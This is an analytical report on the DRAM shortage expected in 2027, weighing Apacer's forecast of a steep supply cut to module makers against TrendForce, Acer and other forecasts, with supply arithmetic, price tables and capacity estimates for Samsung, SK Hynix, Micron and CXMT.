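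HBM still matters more than the 5% suggests. When DDR5 prices rise this much, chip makers would normally switch every available wafer to DDR5, but they have committed up to a fifth of their wafers to HBM orders, and that share is growing. Still, AI data centers are a more accurate explanation for the shortage than HBM alone, because they buy both HBM and server memory. If HBM demand weakened, chip makers could use the freed wafers for server modules, and module makers might get little of that supply for the PC and industrial market until cloud providers had enough.

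### The retirement of DDR4

The big three had a separate reason to stop making DDR4, which sold at low prices in early 2025 and occupied old lines that put fewer bits on each wafer than newer processes do. In its June 2025 call, Micron already attributed shortages of DDR4 and its low-power relative LPDDR4 to the end of their production, according to Dafinchi. That October, TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that the Korean and American chip makers' focus on HBM and newer processes was tightening DDR4 supply, and that the Taiwanese manufacturers Nanya and Winbond were helping to stabilize the market.

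Moving production to HBM reduces total DRAM output, but retiring DDR4 does not have the same effect. A line converted from DDR4 to DDR5 on a newer process loses some production during the changeover, then produces more bits than before, so total supply can grow even as DDR4 almost disappears.

The owner of a DDR4 machine can't fit a DDR5 module without replacing the main board and often the processor, because the two types use different sockets and electrical signals. Borecraft's *Korea's HBM bet is widening the squeeze into DDR4 and back-end test* describes Taiwanese manufacturers stepping in to supply DDR4, but they are far smaller than the companies leaving that market. This exit alone could steeply reduce deliveries from the big three to Apacer, which has industrial customers.

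### OpenAI's letters of intent

In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, which would supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The reported volume was 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cites an estimate that this could be as much as 40% of world production.

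Accounts differ on what the figure of 900,000 wafers a month meant. According to Capital Brief, OpenAI's statement presented it as a target for the two chip makers' expanded production. DIGITIMES described it as OpenAI's maximum possible long-term need for conventional DRAM and HBM combined, and reported that both chip makers had confirmed the figure. Particle News places the need "toward 2029". Contrary Research reports that OpenAI wanted to buy uncut wafers, which would leave the type of memory undecided.

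The chip makers could not have supplied that amount in 2026 without abandoning most of their other customers. By Omdia's figures, Samsung and SK Hynix together can process about 1.24 million DRAM wafers a month this year, so OpenAI would have taken 73% of them. If all of OpenAI's wafers were used for HBM, and HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, then 40% of the world's wafers would hold about 18% of its DRAM bits.

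The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* points out that the letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything or the chip makers to deliver. It links the announcement to the surge in contract prices that followed. The news may well have encouraged other buyers to stock up. But contract prices for server memory were already rising in September 2025, and when TrendForce raised its fourth-quarter forecast at the end of October, it cited cloud providers' data-center expansion.

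A year later OpenAI was still looking for memory. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to South Korea at the start of November 2026 to secure enough chips. He met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, but neither company announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. OpenAI may have bought some memory under undisclosed contracts. But if it had a firm claim on 900,000 wafers a month, Altman would have had little need to make the trip. The letters alone give Samsung and SK Hynix no reason to cut module makers' allocation in 2027.

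## The module makers' case for a steep cut

Chip makers could cut module makers' supply steeply even without a giant order from OpenAI or anyone else. Module makers argue that in a shortage, chip makers supply cloud providers, AI companies and the largest PC and phone makers first, leaving module makers to share the rest. Their supply can therefore fall even while total supply grows, if the other buyers' purchases grow by more.

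### How long-term agreements set the order

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have reasons to favor other buyers even when no contract requires it. Cloud providers place large orders and accept high prices. The chip makers also earn the margin on the module when they use chips in their own server modules, but earn only the chip price when they sell to Apacer or Adata.

A long-term agreement turns this preference into an obligation. Suppose a chip maker plans to produce 100 units next year and has promised 80 of them to contract customers. If a new production line starts late and output is only 95, the contract customers still get 80. Buyers without contracts get 15 instead of 20, a 25% cut caused by a 5% loss of output.

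SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July 2026 that customers were locking in long-term contracts (Quartz, 2026). The module maker Team Group said chip makers had already committed a large share of their capacity through 2027, as Han reports in *AI server demand locks up memory supply through 2027*. Some of Micron's contracts run into 2030 and 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*.

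The parties seldom publish their terms, but the usual ones suit large buyers better than module makers. A buyer that prepays helps finance the chip maker's expansion and has more to lose by backing out. Bank of America estimated that the largest cloud companies would make about $851 billion in capital investments in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027 (Yang and Li, 2026, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*). Apacer, by comparison, was arranging to borrow up to $124 million.

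Price terms can also be riskier for a module maker than for a cloud provider. A contract may fix the price, set a minimum and maximum, or reserve chips at each quarter's contract price. If a module maker agrees to a fixed price and the market price halves, its customers will expect cheaper modules while it still owes the old price for the chips. A cloud provider in the same position would also overpay, but it does not have to resell the memory.

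The Chinese brokerage 国联民生, quoted by 东方财富网, says chip makers combine these long-term contracts with cautious investment and control of supply to reduce swings in their earnings.

Some module makers have secured supply. Transcend said in June that Samsung would keep supplying it with DDR4 through 2027, according to *Transcend says Samsung DDR4 supply secured through 2027 as memory prices rise* (Han, 2026). Priority for DRAM therefore also varies among module makers, with those that have secured supply ahead of those that don't.

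By August 2026 the chip makers had promised most of their 2027 output, though perhaps not all of it. DIGITIMES reported in Chinese that the big three had sold out of DRAM and HBM, but Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026), the English counterpart, is more cautious and reports that manufacturers had completed "much of" their negotiations. In late November, EconoTimes cited Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, as saying that the company had sold about 75% of its 2027 capacity, which supports the more cautious report.

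Micron earns about 23% of DRAM revenue, so the unsold quarter of its capacity would be roughly 6% of the industry's output. If module makers normally take between an eighth and a sixth of all bits, that is a third to a half of their usual supply. But module makers would have to compete for it with larger customers who also want more. Even a full order book would not show how much they are getting, because some of the orders may be theirs.

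### The arithmetic of coming last

Three numbers determine the size of the cut. Let m be module makers' share of conventional DRAM bits in 2026, g the growth in the supply of conventional bits in 2027, and c the growth in the bits that all other buyers take. If the total supply in 2026 is 1, module makers receive m and everyone else receives 1 − m. In 2027 the total is 1 + g and the other buyers take (1 − m)(1 + c). Module makers get the remainder, which as a fraction of their 2026 supply is:

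[(1 + g) − (1 − m)(1 + c)] / m

The formula can also be written as (1 + c) − (c − g)/m, which shows why a small share is dangerous. The gap between the two growth rates is divided by m, the module makers' share, so a gap of 7 percentage points subtracts 70 percentage points from their supply if their share is 10%, and 47 if it is 15%.

The industry forecast that 财联社 and Digital Citizen cite has conventional DRAM supply growing by 15% a year and demand by 22%, a gap of seven percentage points. If module makers received 10% of supply in 2026 and other buyers take 22% more in 2027, module makers' supply falls by 48%. If their share was 15%, it falls by about 25%.

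| Module makers' share in 2026 (illustrative) | Change in their supply if other buyers take 22% more | Growth in other buyers' purchases that causes a 70% cut | Growth that leaves module makers with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −48% | 24% | 28% |
| 15% | −25% | 30% | 35% |
| 20% | −13% | 36% | 44% |

The shares in the table are illustrative because module makers' actual share is unknown. The earlier estimate from 2025 revenue implies between 13% and 18% of conventional DRAM, which is closer to the 15% row than to the 10% row. The share could be lower in 2026 if chip makers had already begun to favor other customers.

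If module makers have a 10% share, the forecast comes close to Chang's figure, because other buyers would need to take only about two percentage points more than 22%. With a 15% share, they would need to take eight points more. If the same growth rates held for a second year and module makers' share was 15%, their supply in 2028 would be 62% below the 2026 level, which is roughly the cut Chang predicted, but a year later.

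The calculation also treats module makers as one company. If the group lost 25% of its supply but Kingston, which has 62% of the group's revenue, lost nothing, the other module makers would share 13% of the group's usual supply instead of 38%, a cut of about 65%. Nothing published shows that Kingston has such protection, but if it does, Chang could be nearly right about companies like Apacer and far too pessimistic about module makers as a group.

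Several assumptions affect the result. The formula assumes that other buyers' purchases don't change with prices, but high prices have already led some PC and phone brands to buy less. It treats all conventional DRAM as interchangeable, but extra LPDDR is no use to a company that needs DDR4. It also counts every manufacturer's output, while Chang was talking about the big three. If Chinese production grows faster than theirs, the big three's supply grows by less than 15%.

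The most doubtful assumption is the strict queue, in which module makers get chips only after suppliers fill every other buyer's order. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in March 2026 that the industry's supply would fall short of demand by more than 20% through 2030, The Korea Times (2026) reported. If module makers account for 10–15% of demand, the other buyers account for 85–90%, which is more than the whole supply. A strict queue would therefore have left module makers with nothing in 2026, but they were still receiving chips.

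Buyers at the front of the queue have borne part of the shortage. TrendForce found that cloud providers and server manufacturers put less RDIMM memory in their servers in the first half of 2026. Nvidia later halved the SOCAMM memory on the modules of its next-generation Vera Rubin Superchip because it expected LPDDR5X to stay scarce through 2027. Module makers can reasonably reply that if Nvidia cannot get all the memory it wants, a company with 1% of the module market has little hope. But each chip that Nvidia and the cloud providers do without is available to another buyer, which lowers c.

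### How far the growth figures can be trusted

The forecast of 15% and 22% has no named author. 财联社 attributes it only to "a report", and Digital Citizen attributes it to industry projections. According to 财联社, memory wafers are forecast to increase by 12% a year and bits by 20%, with about half going to HBM.

The supply figures are consistent if "half" means half of the new wafers. On TrendForce's figures, HBM takes 22 of every 100 DRAM wafers at the end of 2026. If 12 wafers are added and 6 of them go to HBM, conventional wafers rise from 78 to 84, or by 7.7%. If 12% more wafers produce 20% more bits, each wafer produces about 7% more bits. Together, these increases give about 15% more conventional DRAM.

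The 22% demand figure is harder to interpret because it may include HBM. 财联社 compares it with the supply of non-HBM memory, while Digital Citizen's table calls it "expected DRAM demand growth". If it does include HBM, demand for conventional DRAM is growing by less than 22%, because HBM demand is growing faster than the rest.

Most of the cut disappears under a slightly higher supply forecast. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* expects total DRAM bits to grow by 24% in 2027. DRAMeXchange expects HBM's share of those bits to rise from 9% to 13%, which leaves growth of about 18.5% for conventional DRAM. If other buyers again take 22% more, module makers lose 13% of their supply if they start with 10% of conventional DRAM, but only 1% if they start with 15%. Because their share is small, a small error in the forecast changes their supply by a much larger percentage, in either direction.

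The Swiss bank UBS was much more pessimistic. *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that the bank expected demand to outpace supply by 17 percentage points through 2027. If that were the gap in growth rates for conventional DRAM in 2027 alone, and supply grew by 15%, module makers would lose about 80% of their supply if their share was 15%, and all of it if their share was 10%. However, the UBS figure is for memory more broadly and may cover more than one year.

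Another way to test a 70% cut is to work out who would take the chips. If Chang's 60% estimate is right, server memory already uses almost half of all conventional wafers. If PC makers, phone makers and other direct buyers took the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, module makers would lose 70% of their supply only if server buyers took about 45% more, assuming module makers have a 10% share, or about 52% more with a 15% share.

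Server buyers say they want increases of this size. SK Hynix's customers have asked for 60–100% more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Chey Tae-won expects memory demand to far exceed supply through 2027* (2026). Chey put the growth in total demand at 50–60% or more. The customers' requests include HBM, and customers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. Still, the requests suggest that chip makers could easily find other buyers for the module makers' chips. Chey also said that "no company has meaningful new capacity coming online next year". If so, supply may grow more slowly than TrendForce expects, which would make the cut larger.

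The arithmetic makes a steep cut plausible but is not enough to confirm the 70% figure. Other buyers' demand is probably large enough to cause a steep cut, but the outcome depends mainly on how much of that demand chip makers choose to meet before they supply module makers.

### What other companies expect

Apacer's competitors also expected a worse 2027. Adata said in August that DRAM supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and that prices would keep rising through the first half of 2027 (Han, *Adata sees memory uptrend extend into 1H27*, 2026). Its chief executive has predicted that the DRAM shortage will last another ten years, Tom's Hardware reports. Team Group expected shortages throughout 2027 (Han, *Team Group 2Q26 profit surges more than 200-fold*, 2026).

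Both companies acted on these forecasts by building up inventory for 2027, as Han reports in *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue* (2026). Like Apacer, they therefore profit if customers believe memory will stay scarce. Their agreement with Chang is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three companies buy from the same few suppliers and may be repeating the same warnings. Neither Adata nor Team Group gave a figure for the cut to module makers. Industry sources later gave a lower estimate than Chang's, with the leading manufacturers' supply shrinking by 30–50% for two to three quarters, according to Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026).

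The chip makers know more about allocation than their customers do. On July 10, two weeks before Apacer's conference, Kwak told Reuters that 2027 would be "the worst year in the industry's history from the supply perspective". He expected demand to exceed SK Hynix's capacity beyond 2030 despite its expansion, according to Yang and Li. 财联社 presents this as consistent with Chang's forecast, and it does support the direction of that forecast. But Kwak was describing demand exceeding capacity, which can happen while production rises. He also spoke on the day SK Hynix began trading on the Nasdaq, when the company had good reason to emphasize strong demand.

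In December 2025, Micron's chief executive said the company could meet only half to two-thirds of demand (NewMaxx, 2025, *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*). Almost a year later, Kota Nosaka, the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were receiving about 50% of the DRAM they requested. He expected the market to tighten further in 2027 and 2028, EconoTimes reports.

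These percentages compare deliveries with requests, so they do not show whether deliveries are falling. Suppose a customer asks Micron for 100 units one year and gets 60, then asks for 150 the next year and gets 75. Micron has met a smaller share of the request, but the customer has received 25% more memory. Chang's 30% compares 2027 deliveries with 2026 deliveries, and a module maker's supply could fall that far only if its chips went to someone else or were never made.

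### The failed forecast of 2021

Module makers have misjudged the market before. In November 2021 Adata reported that its net profit had fallen 98% from the previous quarter, to NT$35 million, after a glut pushed down DRAM prices. According to the Taipei Times, the company still expected conditions to start improving in early 2022, as people replaced their PCs to run Windows 11, and the glut to end in the second half of that year.

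Part of Adata's reasoning resembles the case for a shortage in 2027. Adata argued that the move to DDR5 would limit the growth of DRAM capacity because the new chips used more wafer capacity than DDR4. But its forecast was wrong about demand, and the slump in PCs and phones prolonged the glut into 2023, when SK Hynix made an operating loss.

The module makers' best reply is that contracts now commit supply in advance. Adata's forecast depended on PC demand the following year, whereas a forecast of 2027 allocation depends partly on agreements that chip makers and their customers have already signed. Chips promised to cloud providers will still go to them even if consumers buy fewer PCs. By September, these agreements were expected to worsen the imbalance in 2027, according to *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026).

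Kwak made a broader version of this argument in August. According to *SK hynix CEO Noh-Jung Kwak* (Lee, 2026), SK Hynix believed that a sudden glut had become less likely because memory was changing from a general-purpose product into one tailored to each customer. This is more convincing for HBM than for the memory that module makers buy, because a manufacturer can sell the standard DDR5 chips used in RDIMMs to someone else if a cloud provider no longer wants them.

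Contracts make Chang's forecast safer than Adata's was, at least against an ordinary fall in consumer demand. They offer less protection against a fall in AI spending, because that spending supports both the contracts and the shortage. If it fell, cloud providers would try to postpone deliveries, and a chip maker might agree in order to keep its largest customers, especially if they had prepaid little.

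Module makers would benefit quickly if other buyers postponed orders. If postponements held the growth in those buyers' purchases to 12% instead of 22%, and total supply still grew by 15%, module makers starting with a 15% share could receive about a third more chips than in 2026 instead of a quarter fewer.

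## The forecasters' case for a tight but growing supply

By late 2026, some cloud providers had begun to cut their planned memory orders for 2027. Market researchers still expected DRAM to stay in short supply throughout 2027, but they also expected total output to grow and prices to rise more slowly each quarter. TrendForce has published the most detailed version of this forecast and revised it several times between July and November.

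### TrendForce's forecasts from July to November 2026

At the end of July, a week after Apacer's conference, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) predicted that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and prices would keep rising. Chip makers were building new factories, but construction and equipment installation would delay a meaningful increase in production until the second half of 2027. Because a wafer takes months to process, most of the extra chips would arrive in 2028. In the meantime, chip makers were getting more bits out of existing factories by moving to newer processes and switching lines between products less often.

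TrendForce estimated that supply in 2026 fell only 1–2% short of demand, while SK chairman Chey put the shortfall at more than 20% and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. The three probably measure demand differently. Chip makers count what customers ask for, including inflated orders, whereas TrendForce may count only what buyers would take at current prices, after some have already settled for less memory per machine. Some buyers are also purchasing extra memory as a precaution, and TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) found that this stockpiling was widening the deficit.

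The price increases were already getting smaller. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, down from the 13–18% it had forecast for the third. TrendForce extended the forecast through 2027 at an event in Seoul on November 18, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The last column of the table compounds the quarterly increases.

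| Quarter | Forecast price rise from previous quarter | Price level (Q4 2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 100 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | 105–110 |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | 108–119 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 108–125 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 108–131 |

The research firm Counterpoint similarly expects smaller price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from around the middle of that year, EconoTimes reports.

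A week later, on November 25, TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.153 trillion, which would be 69% more than in 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). TrendForce still expected the market to be tight all year, with contract prices possibly flat in the second half.

TrendForce added a forecast for 2028 on November 27, which the Japanese technology site すまほん!! (2026) describes in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？*. In the base case, the supply of DRAM bits grows strongly from 2026 to 2028, growth in server shipments slows in 2028, and contract prices for all types of DRAM start to fall in the first quarter of that year. In the pessimistic case, server manufacturers cut their purchases further, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027.

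TrendForce attributed the change to buyers who, early in the fourth quarter, began reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. They were unsure how American policy would affect data-center construction after the midterm elections, and whether Nvidia would keep financing "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. New American export rules also limited the supply of advanced AI chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that these factors had so far slowed DRAM purchasing only slightly overall. The same outlet reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs had cut its share-price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix on similar grounds. Goldman thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, but was cautious about 2028.

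### How much of the revenue growth is price

Revenue can rise 69% even if prices barely rise in the second half of 2027, because prices rose so steeply in early 2026. At the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts, conventional DRAM cost about four times as much at the end of 2026 as at the end of 2025. Prices were much lower in the first months of 2026, so the year-end price was about 27% above the year's average. Adding the increases forecast for 2027 makes that year's average price about 45% higher than the 2026 average.

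If revenue grows by 69% and the average price by 45%, the number of bits sold grows by about 16%. That is close to the 15% growth in conventional supply that 财联社 cited. The estimate is rough because the revenue figure includes HBM and the price forecasts do not. If total DRAM bits instead grow by 24%, as TrendForce forecasts, average revenue per bit would have to rise by 36%. In both calculations, price contributes more than volume to the growth in revenue.

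TrendForce's November cut was also small compared with its earlier increases. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised its estimate of the memory market, DRAM and NAND together, from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion for 2026 and from $842.7 billion to $1.28 trillion for 2027. The reduced November forecasts for DRAM and NAND total $1.57 trillion, still 23% above the May estimate for 2027.

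Other forecasters expect much less revenue. In August the American research firm Gartner (2026) forecast memory revenue of $837 billion in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027, a rise of 28%. If bits grow by about 20%, the average price would rise by only about 7%. Prices ended 2026 well above their average for the year, so Gartner's forecast would imply that they fall during 2027, unless Gartner assumed a much flatter price path in 2026 than TrendForce did. Forecasters agree more on the direction of the market than on its size, and revenue forecasts that differ by $500 billion are poor evidence of how many chips any buyer will receive.

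### Cloud providers' budgets and the orders they cut

TrendForce's forecast depends heavily on how much a few large cloud providers are willing to spend. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimated that their capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. DRAM and NAND would take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Most of the change comes from rising prices. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected a further rise of about 270% during 2026. It also thought HBM contract prices could rise 70–140% in 2027.

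These percentages imply that the providers would spend 9% less in 2027 than in 2026 on everything other than memory, including processors, buildings, networks and power equipment. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would rise from $93 to $202 between 2026 and 2027, and everything else would fall from $105 to $95. That fall is hard to believe, because TrendForce expected server shipments to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026. Either total spending will grow by more than 50%, or memory's share will stay below 68%.

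TrendForce considered that providers might raise their budgets again or put less memory in each system, for example by using smaller RDIMM configurations or AI chips with less HBM. The estimate predates the November revision, which lowered the price outlook. A September forecast from Morgan Stanley, as summarized by 第一财经, puts memory's share lower, at more than half of $1.2 trillion in cloud capital spending.

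Budgets this large also give reason to doubt that demand will hold up. TrendForce noted in July that some providers had negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more cash than their operations brought in. If memory stayed expensive throughout 2027, they might have to cut back.

Several Chinese cloud providers did cut back, though apparently for other reasons. From the start of the fourth quarter, they reduced the server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth* carries TrendForce's release on the cuts. すまほん!! reports that North American providers immediately bought the DRAM this freed, while GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) says they took "much of" it.

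This is some of the best evidence for the module makers' argument about who gets served first. No contract reserved these chips for the Chinese providers, so the chip makers could have offered them to anyone, including Apacer and Adata, but they sold them to other cloud providers. A small part may still have reached module makers, and some of it may have been in forms they could not easily use, such as finished server modules. But the episode suggests that a fall in one cloud provider's demand helps module makers only when no other cloud provider wants the chips.

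### Weaker demand for PCs and phones

High memory prices reduce demand for the devices that contain memory. TrendForce's *Rising Memory Prices Weigh on Consumer Markets* (2025) explains that costlier memory makes devices more expensive to build, so brands raise their prices and consumers put off buying a replacement. The report, published in November 2025, lowered TrendForce's 2026 forecasts for smartphones and notebooks. By July 2026, TrendForce expected shipments of both to fall again in 2027. In October it found that memory costs were already holding down notebook sales and smartphone production. According to EconoTimes, Counterpoint expects higher phone prices to affect price-sensitive buyers in emerging markets most.

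Fewer phones and PCs should leave more memory for others. But module makers gain only if PC and phone makers buy fewer chips and chip makers keep making that kind of memory. In October neither condition seemed to hold for PCs. Evertiq reports that PC makers were still buying aggressively because they expected tight supply in 2027, even as notebook sales suffered. TrendForce also warned that PC DRAM supply could decline in 2027 as chip makers moved more capacity to servers.

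If PC makers ordered 10% less DDR5, which servers also use, a chip maker could offer the difference to module makers, who sell to much the same hesitant consumers. Or it could plan the next quarter's wafers for RDIMMs, the server memory modules that Evertiq describes as still undersupplied. As long as server buyers will pay the higher price, weak PC demand mainly helps chip makers supply them.

Phones use LPDDR, which few module makers buy, so a slump in phone sales helps them only if chip makers convert the capacity to another type of memory. Large phone makers are also trying to secure their supply. EconoTimes, citing the Korean newspaper Maeil Business, reports that Apple was close to a multi-year DRAM contract with Samsung starting in 2027.

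The stocks PC makers have built up could matter more in the long run. If the shortage turns out milder than feared, they can use these stocks and order less for several months. That would resemble the fall in inventories in TrendForce's pessimistic case. There were early signs of this in November, when buyers in the spot market for consumer DRAM preferred to use up their existing stocks, according to すまほん!!. TrendForce also thought that consumer DRAM demand might grow less than expected in 2027, while Nanya and Winbond were supplying some of the memory that the big three no longer made. A module maker in such a market may get fewer chips from the big three and still have enough for its remaining customers.

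### Why NAND flash loosens first

TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling from the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). It expects DRAM prices to fall about a year later. In July, it had expected NAND supply to loosen only in the second half of 2027.

NAND supply is growing faster. GeekRadar reports a forecast of 25–30% more bits in 2027. Manufacturers are opening new factories and building chips with more layers of memory cells, which puts more bits on each wafer. Chinese manufacturers are also expanding, and TrendForce expects their share of the world's NAND bits to reach nearly 19%. No NAND product takes up a rising share of wafers as HBM does in DRAM, so new NAND capacity adds more directly to the supply of saleable bits.

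Demand is also weaker. PC brands have reduced the storage in their mainstream models to save money, which lowers NAND sales even if they sell as many PCs. Chinese cloud providers cut their 2027 orders for enterprise solid-state drives because they feared they would not get enough AI processors for the new data centers that would use the drives. Extra orders from North America did not make up for the cuts.

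NAND revenue should still grow by 29% in 2027, to $419 billion, because prices at the start of the year are well above the 2026 average. Cheaper flash would reduce module makers' costs for the solid-state drives they sell, but also the value of any flash they hold in stock. In October Evertiq reported that module makers had become more cautious about buying NAND wafers because retail customers could no longer afford the prices. Cheaper NAND in 2027 would be weak evidence about module makers' access to DRAM.

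### What growing supply means for Chang's figure

TrendForce expects total DRAM supply to grow, but deliveries to module makers could still fall by 70%. Chang's figure is harder to reconcile with TrendForce's breakdown by use.

In August TrendForce estimated that HBM and RDIMMs made up 51% of the DRAM bits supplied in 2026, and that the combined supply of HBM and server DRAM would grow by 27% in 2027. The remaining 49% includes memory for phones and PCs and most of what module makers sell. The table compares two possible totals for DRAM supply in 2027. In the first, conventional DRAM grows by 15% and HBM by 50–60%. The second uses TrendForce's forecast of 24% growth for all DRAM.

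| DRAM bits (2026 total = 100) | 2026 | 2027, conventional DRAM up 15% | 2027, all DRAM up 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM and server memory | 51 | 65 | 65 |
| Everything else | 49 | 54 | 59 |
| Total | 100 | 119 | 124 |

Even at the lower total, 10% more memory is left for phones, PCs, industrial equipment and module makers than in 2026. For module makers to lose 70% of their supply, the other buyers in this group would have to take 28% more than in 2026 if module makers started with 10% of conventional DRAM, or 41% more if they started with 15%. These buyers are mostly phone and PC makers, and TrendForce expects them to ship fewer devices. Stockpiling could explain some increase, but it is unlikely to explain one this large for a whole year.

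The obvious weakness of this test is that TrendForce may have underestimated how much capacity would go to servers. It warned in October that PC DRAM supply could decline, which is hard to reconcile with 10% more memory for everything other than servers unless phones and other devices take the whole increase. Excluding HBM, which grows faster, the August figures imply that conventional server memory grows by only about 21%. If conventional supply grew by 15% and phone and PC makers bought as much as in 2026, server buyers would have to take about 48% more to cut module makers' supply by 70%. That assumes module makers started with 10% of conventional DRAM; if they started with 15%, server buyers would have to take about 55% more. SK Hynix's customers have asked for increases of about that size, but TrendForce did not expect chip makers to be able to deliver them.

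The figures also include manufacturers outside the big three. If Nanya, Winbond and the Chinese manufacturers provide much of the growth in memory for ordinary devices, total supply for those devices could grow even if the big three deliver less. TrendForce's August forecast therefore makes a 70% cut to module makers' combined supply look unlikely, but a small company that depends on one of the big three for an older type of memory, such as DDR4, could still face a cut of that size.

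TrendForce expected supply to stay tight until the end of 2027, while Apacer firmly forecast a shortage only until the middle of the year. Even if contract prices were flat in the second half, module makers might still be unable to get chips, because prices can stop rising once large buyers have enough, while smaller customers are still waiting for deliveries.

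## The case that the shortage is easing

By September 2026, at least one large buyer of memory thought most of the shortage was over. Jason Chen, chairman and chief executive of the Taiwanese PC maker Acer, said memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5, as Lee reported in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says* (2026). TechSpot's *Acer CEO says PC prices could fall by 2027* reports his claim that supply of most other memory and solid-state drives had caught up with demand.

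### Acer's argument

Chen thinks suppliers predict shortages until 2030 or beyond to protect their margins. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) gives recent quarterly gross margins of 87.6% for the Chinese chip maker CXMT, 84.9% for Micron and 83.2% for SK Hynix. The ten-year shortage that Adata's chairman predicts would also benefit Adata, which held more than NT$30 billion of chips in late February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adata chairman says DRAM shortage will last another 10 years*.

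Chen also expects new, cheaper Chinese memory to bring prices down. Kyung-Hyeon Kye, who once ran Samsung's chip business, similarly thought Chinese expansion could begin to ease the shortage by late 2027, according to Outlook Respawn's *Chinese DRAM Expansion Could Lower Memory Prices by 2027* (2026). The weak November spot market for consumer DRAM and falling sales of phones and notebooks also fit Chen's account.

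Acer buys memory and would gain if suppliers stopped raising prices, so Chen has as much reason to play down the shortage as Chang has to stress it. But Chen was less optimistic early in 2026, when he expected shortages to last at least until the middle of the year, according to Lee and Strom in *Memory chip shortage will last until mid-2026, says Acer CEO*.

In September, Chen still expected PC prices to rise by 5–20% later in 2026, peak in the first half of 2027 and start to fall in the second half. Inventory may explain some of the delay, because PCs built with expensive chips must sell for enough to cover the cost of those chips. Acer's inventory had reached a record by June, according to DIGITIMES's *Acer builds inventory to record high; price increases slowing*.

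Chang expected severe shortages until at least the middle of 2027, so he and Chen nearly agree on timing. They disagree about how easily a buyer can get chips now, but each may be right about his own company. Chip makers serve Acer, a large PC maker, ahead of most module makers, so Acer can have enough memory while Apacer runs short.

The claim that suppliers are exaggerating the shortage is harder to accept. If ordinary memory were plentiful, PC makers could refuse the price increases and buy elsewhere. Samsung and SK Hynix have also brought forward the opening of new factories, which makes sense only if they expect strong demand to last.

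### How much CXMT can make

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM manufacturer and the world's fourth largest. The city of Hefei helped found it in 2016 and funded it through almost a decade of losses. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that its capacity will grow from 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026. *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026) gives the same target. The table shows Wang and colleagues' estimates for the four largest manufacturers, in thousands of wafers a month.

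| Company | Capacity at end of 2026 | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720 | 15 | 50 | 110 |
| SK Hynix | 595 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Micron | 385 | 30 | 90 | 115 |
| CXMT | 350 | 85 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 2,050 | 190 | 270 | 395 |

If each company adds capacity evenly through the year, the four will average about 12% more capacity in 2027 than in 2026. That matches the wafer forecast 财联社 cited. CXMT accounts for about a third of the increase, which is the best evidence for Chen's view.

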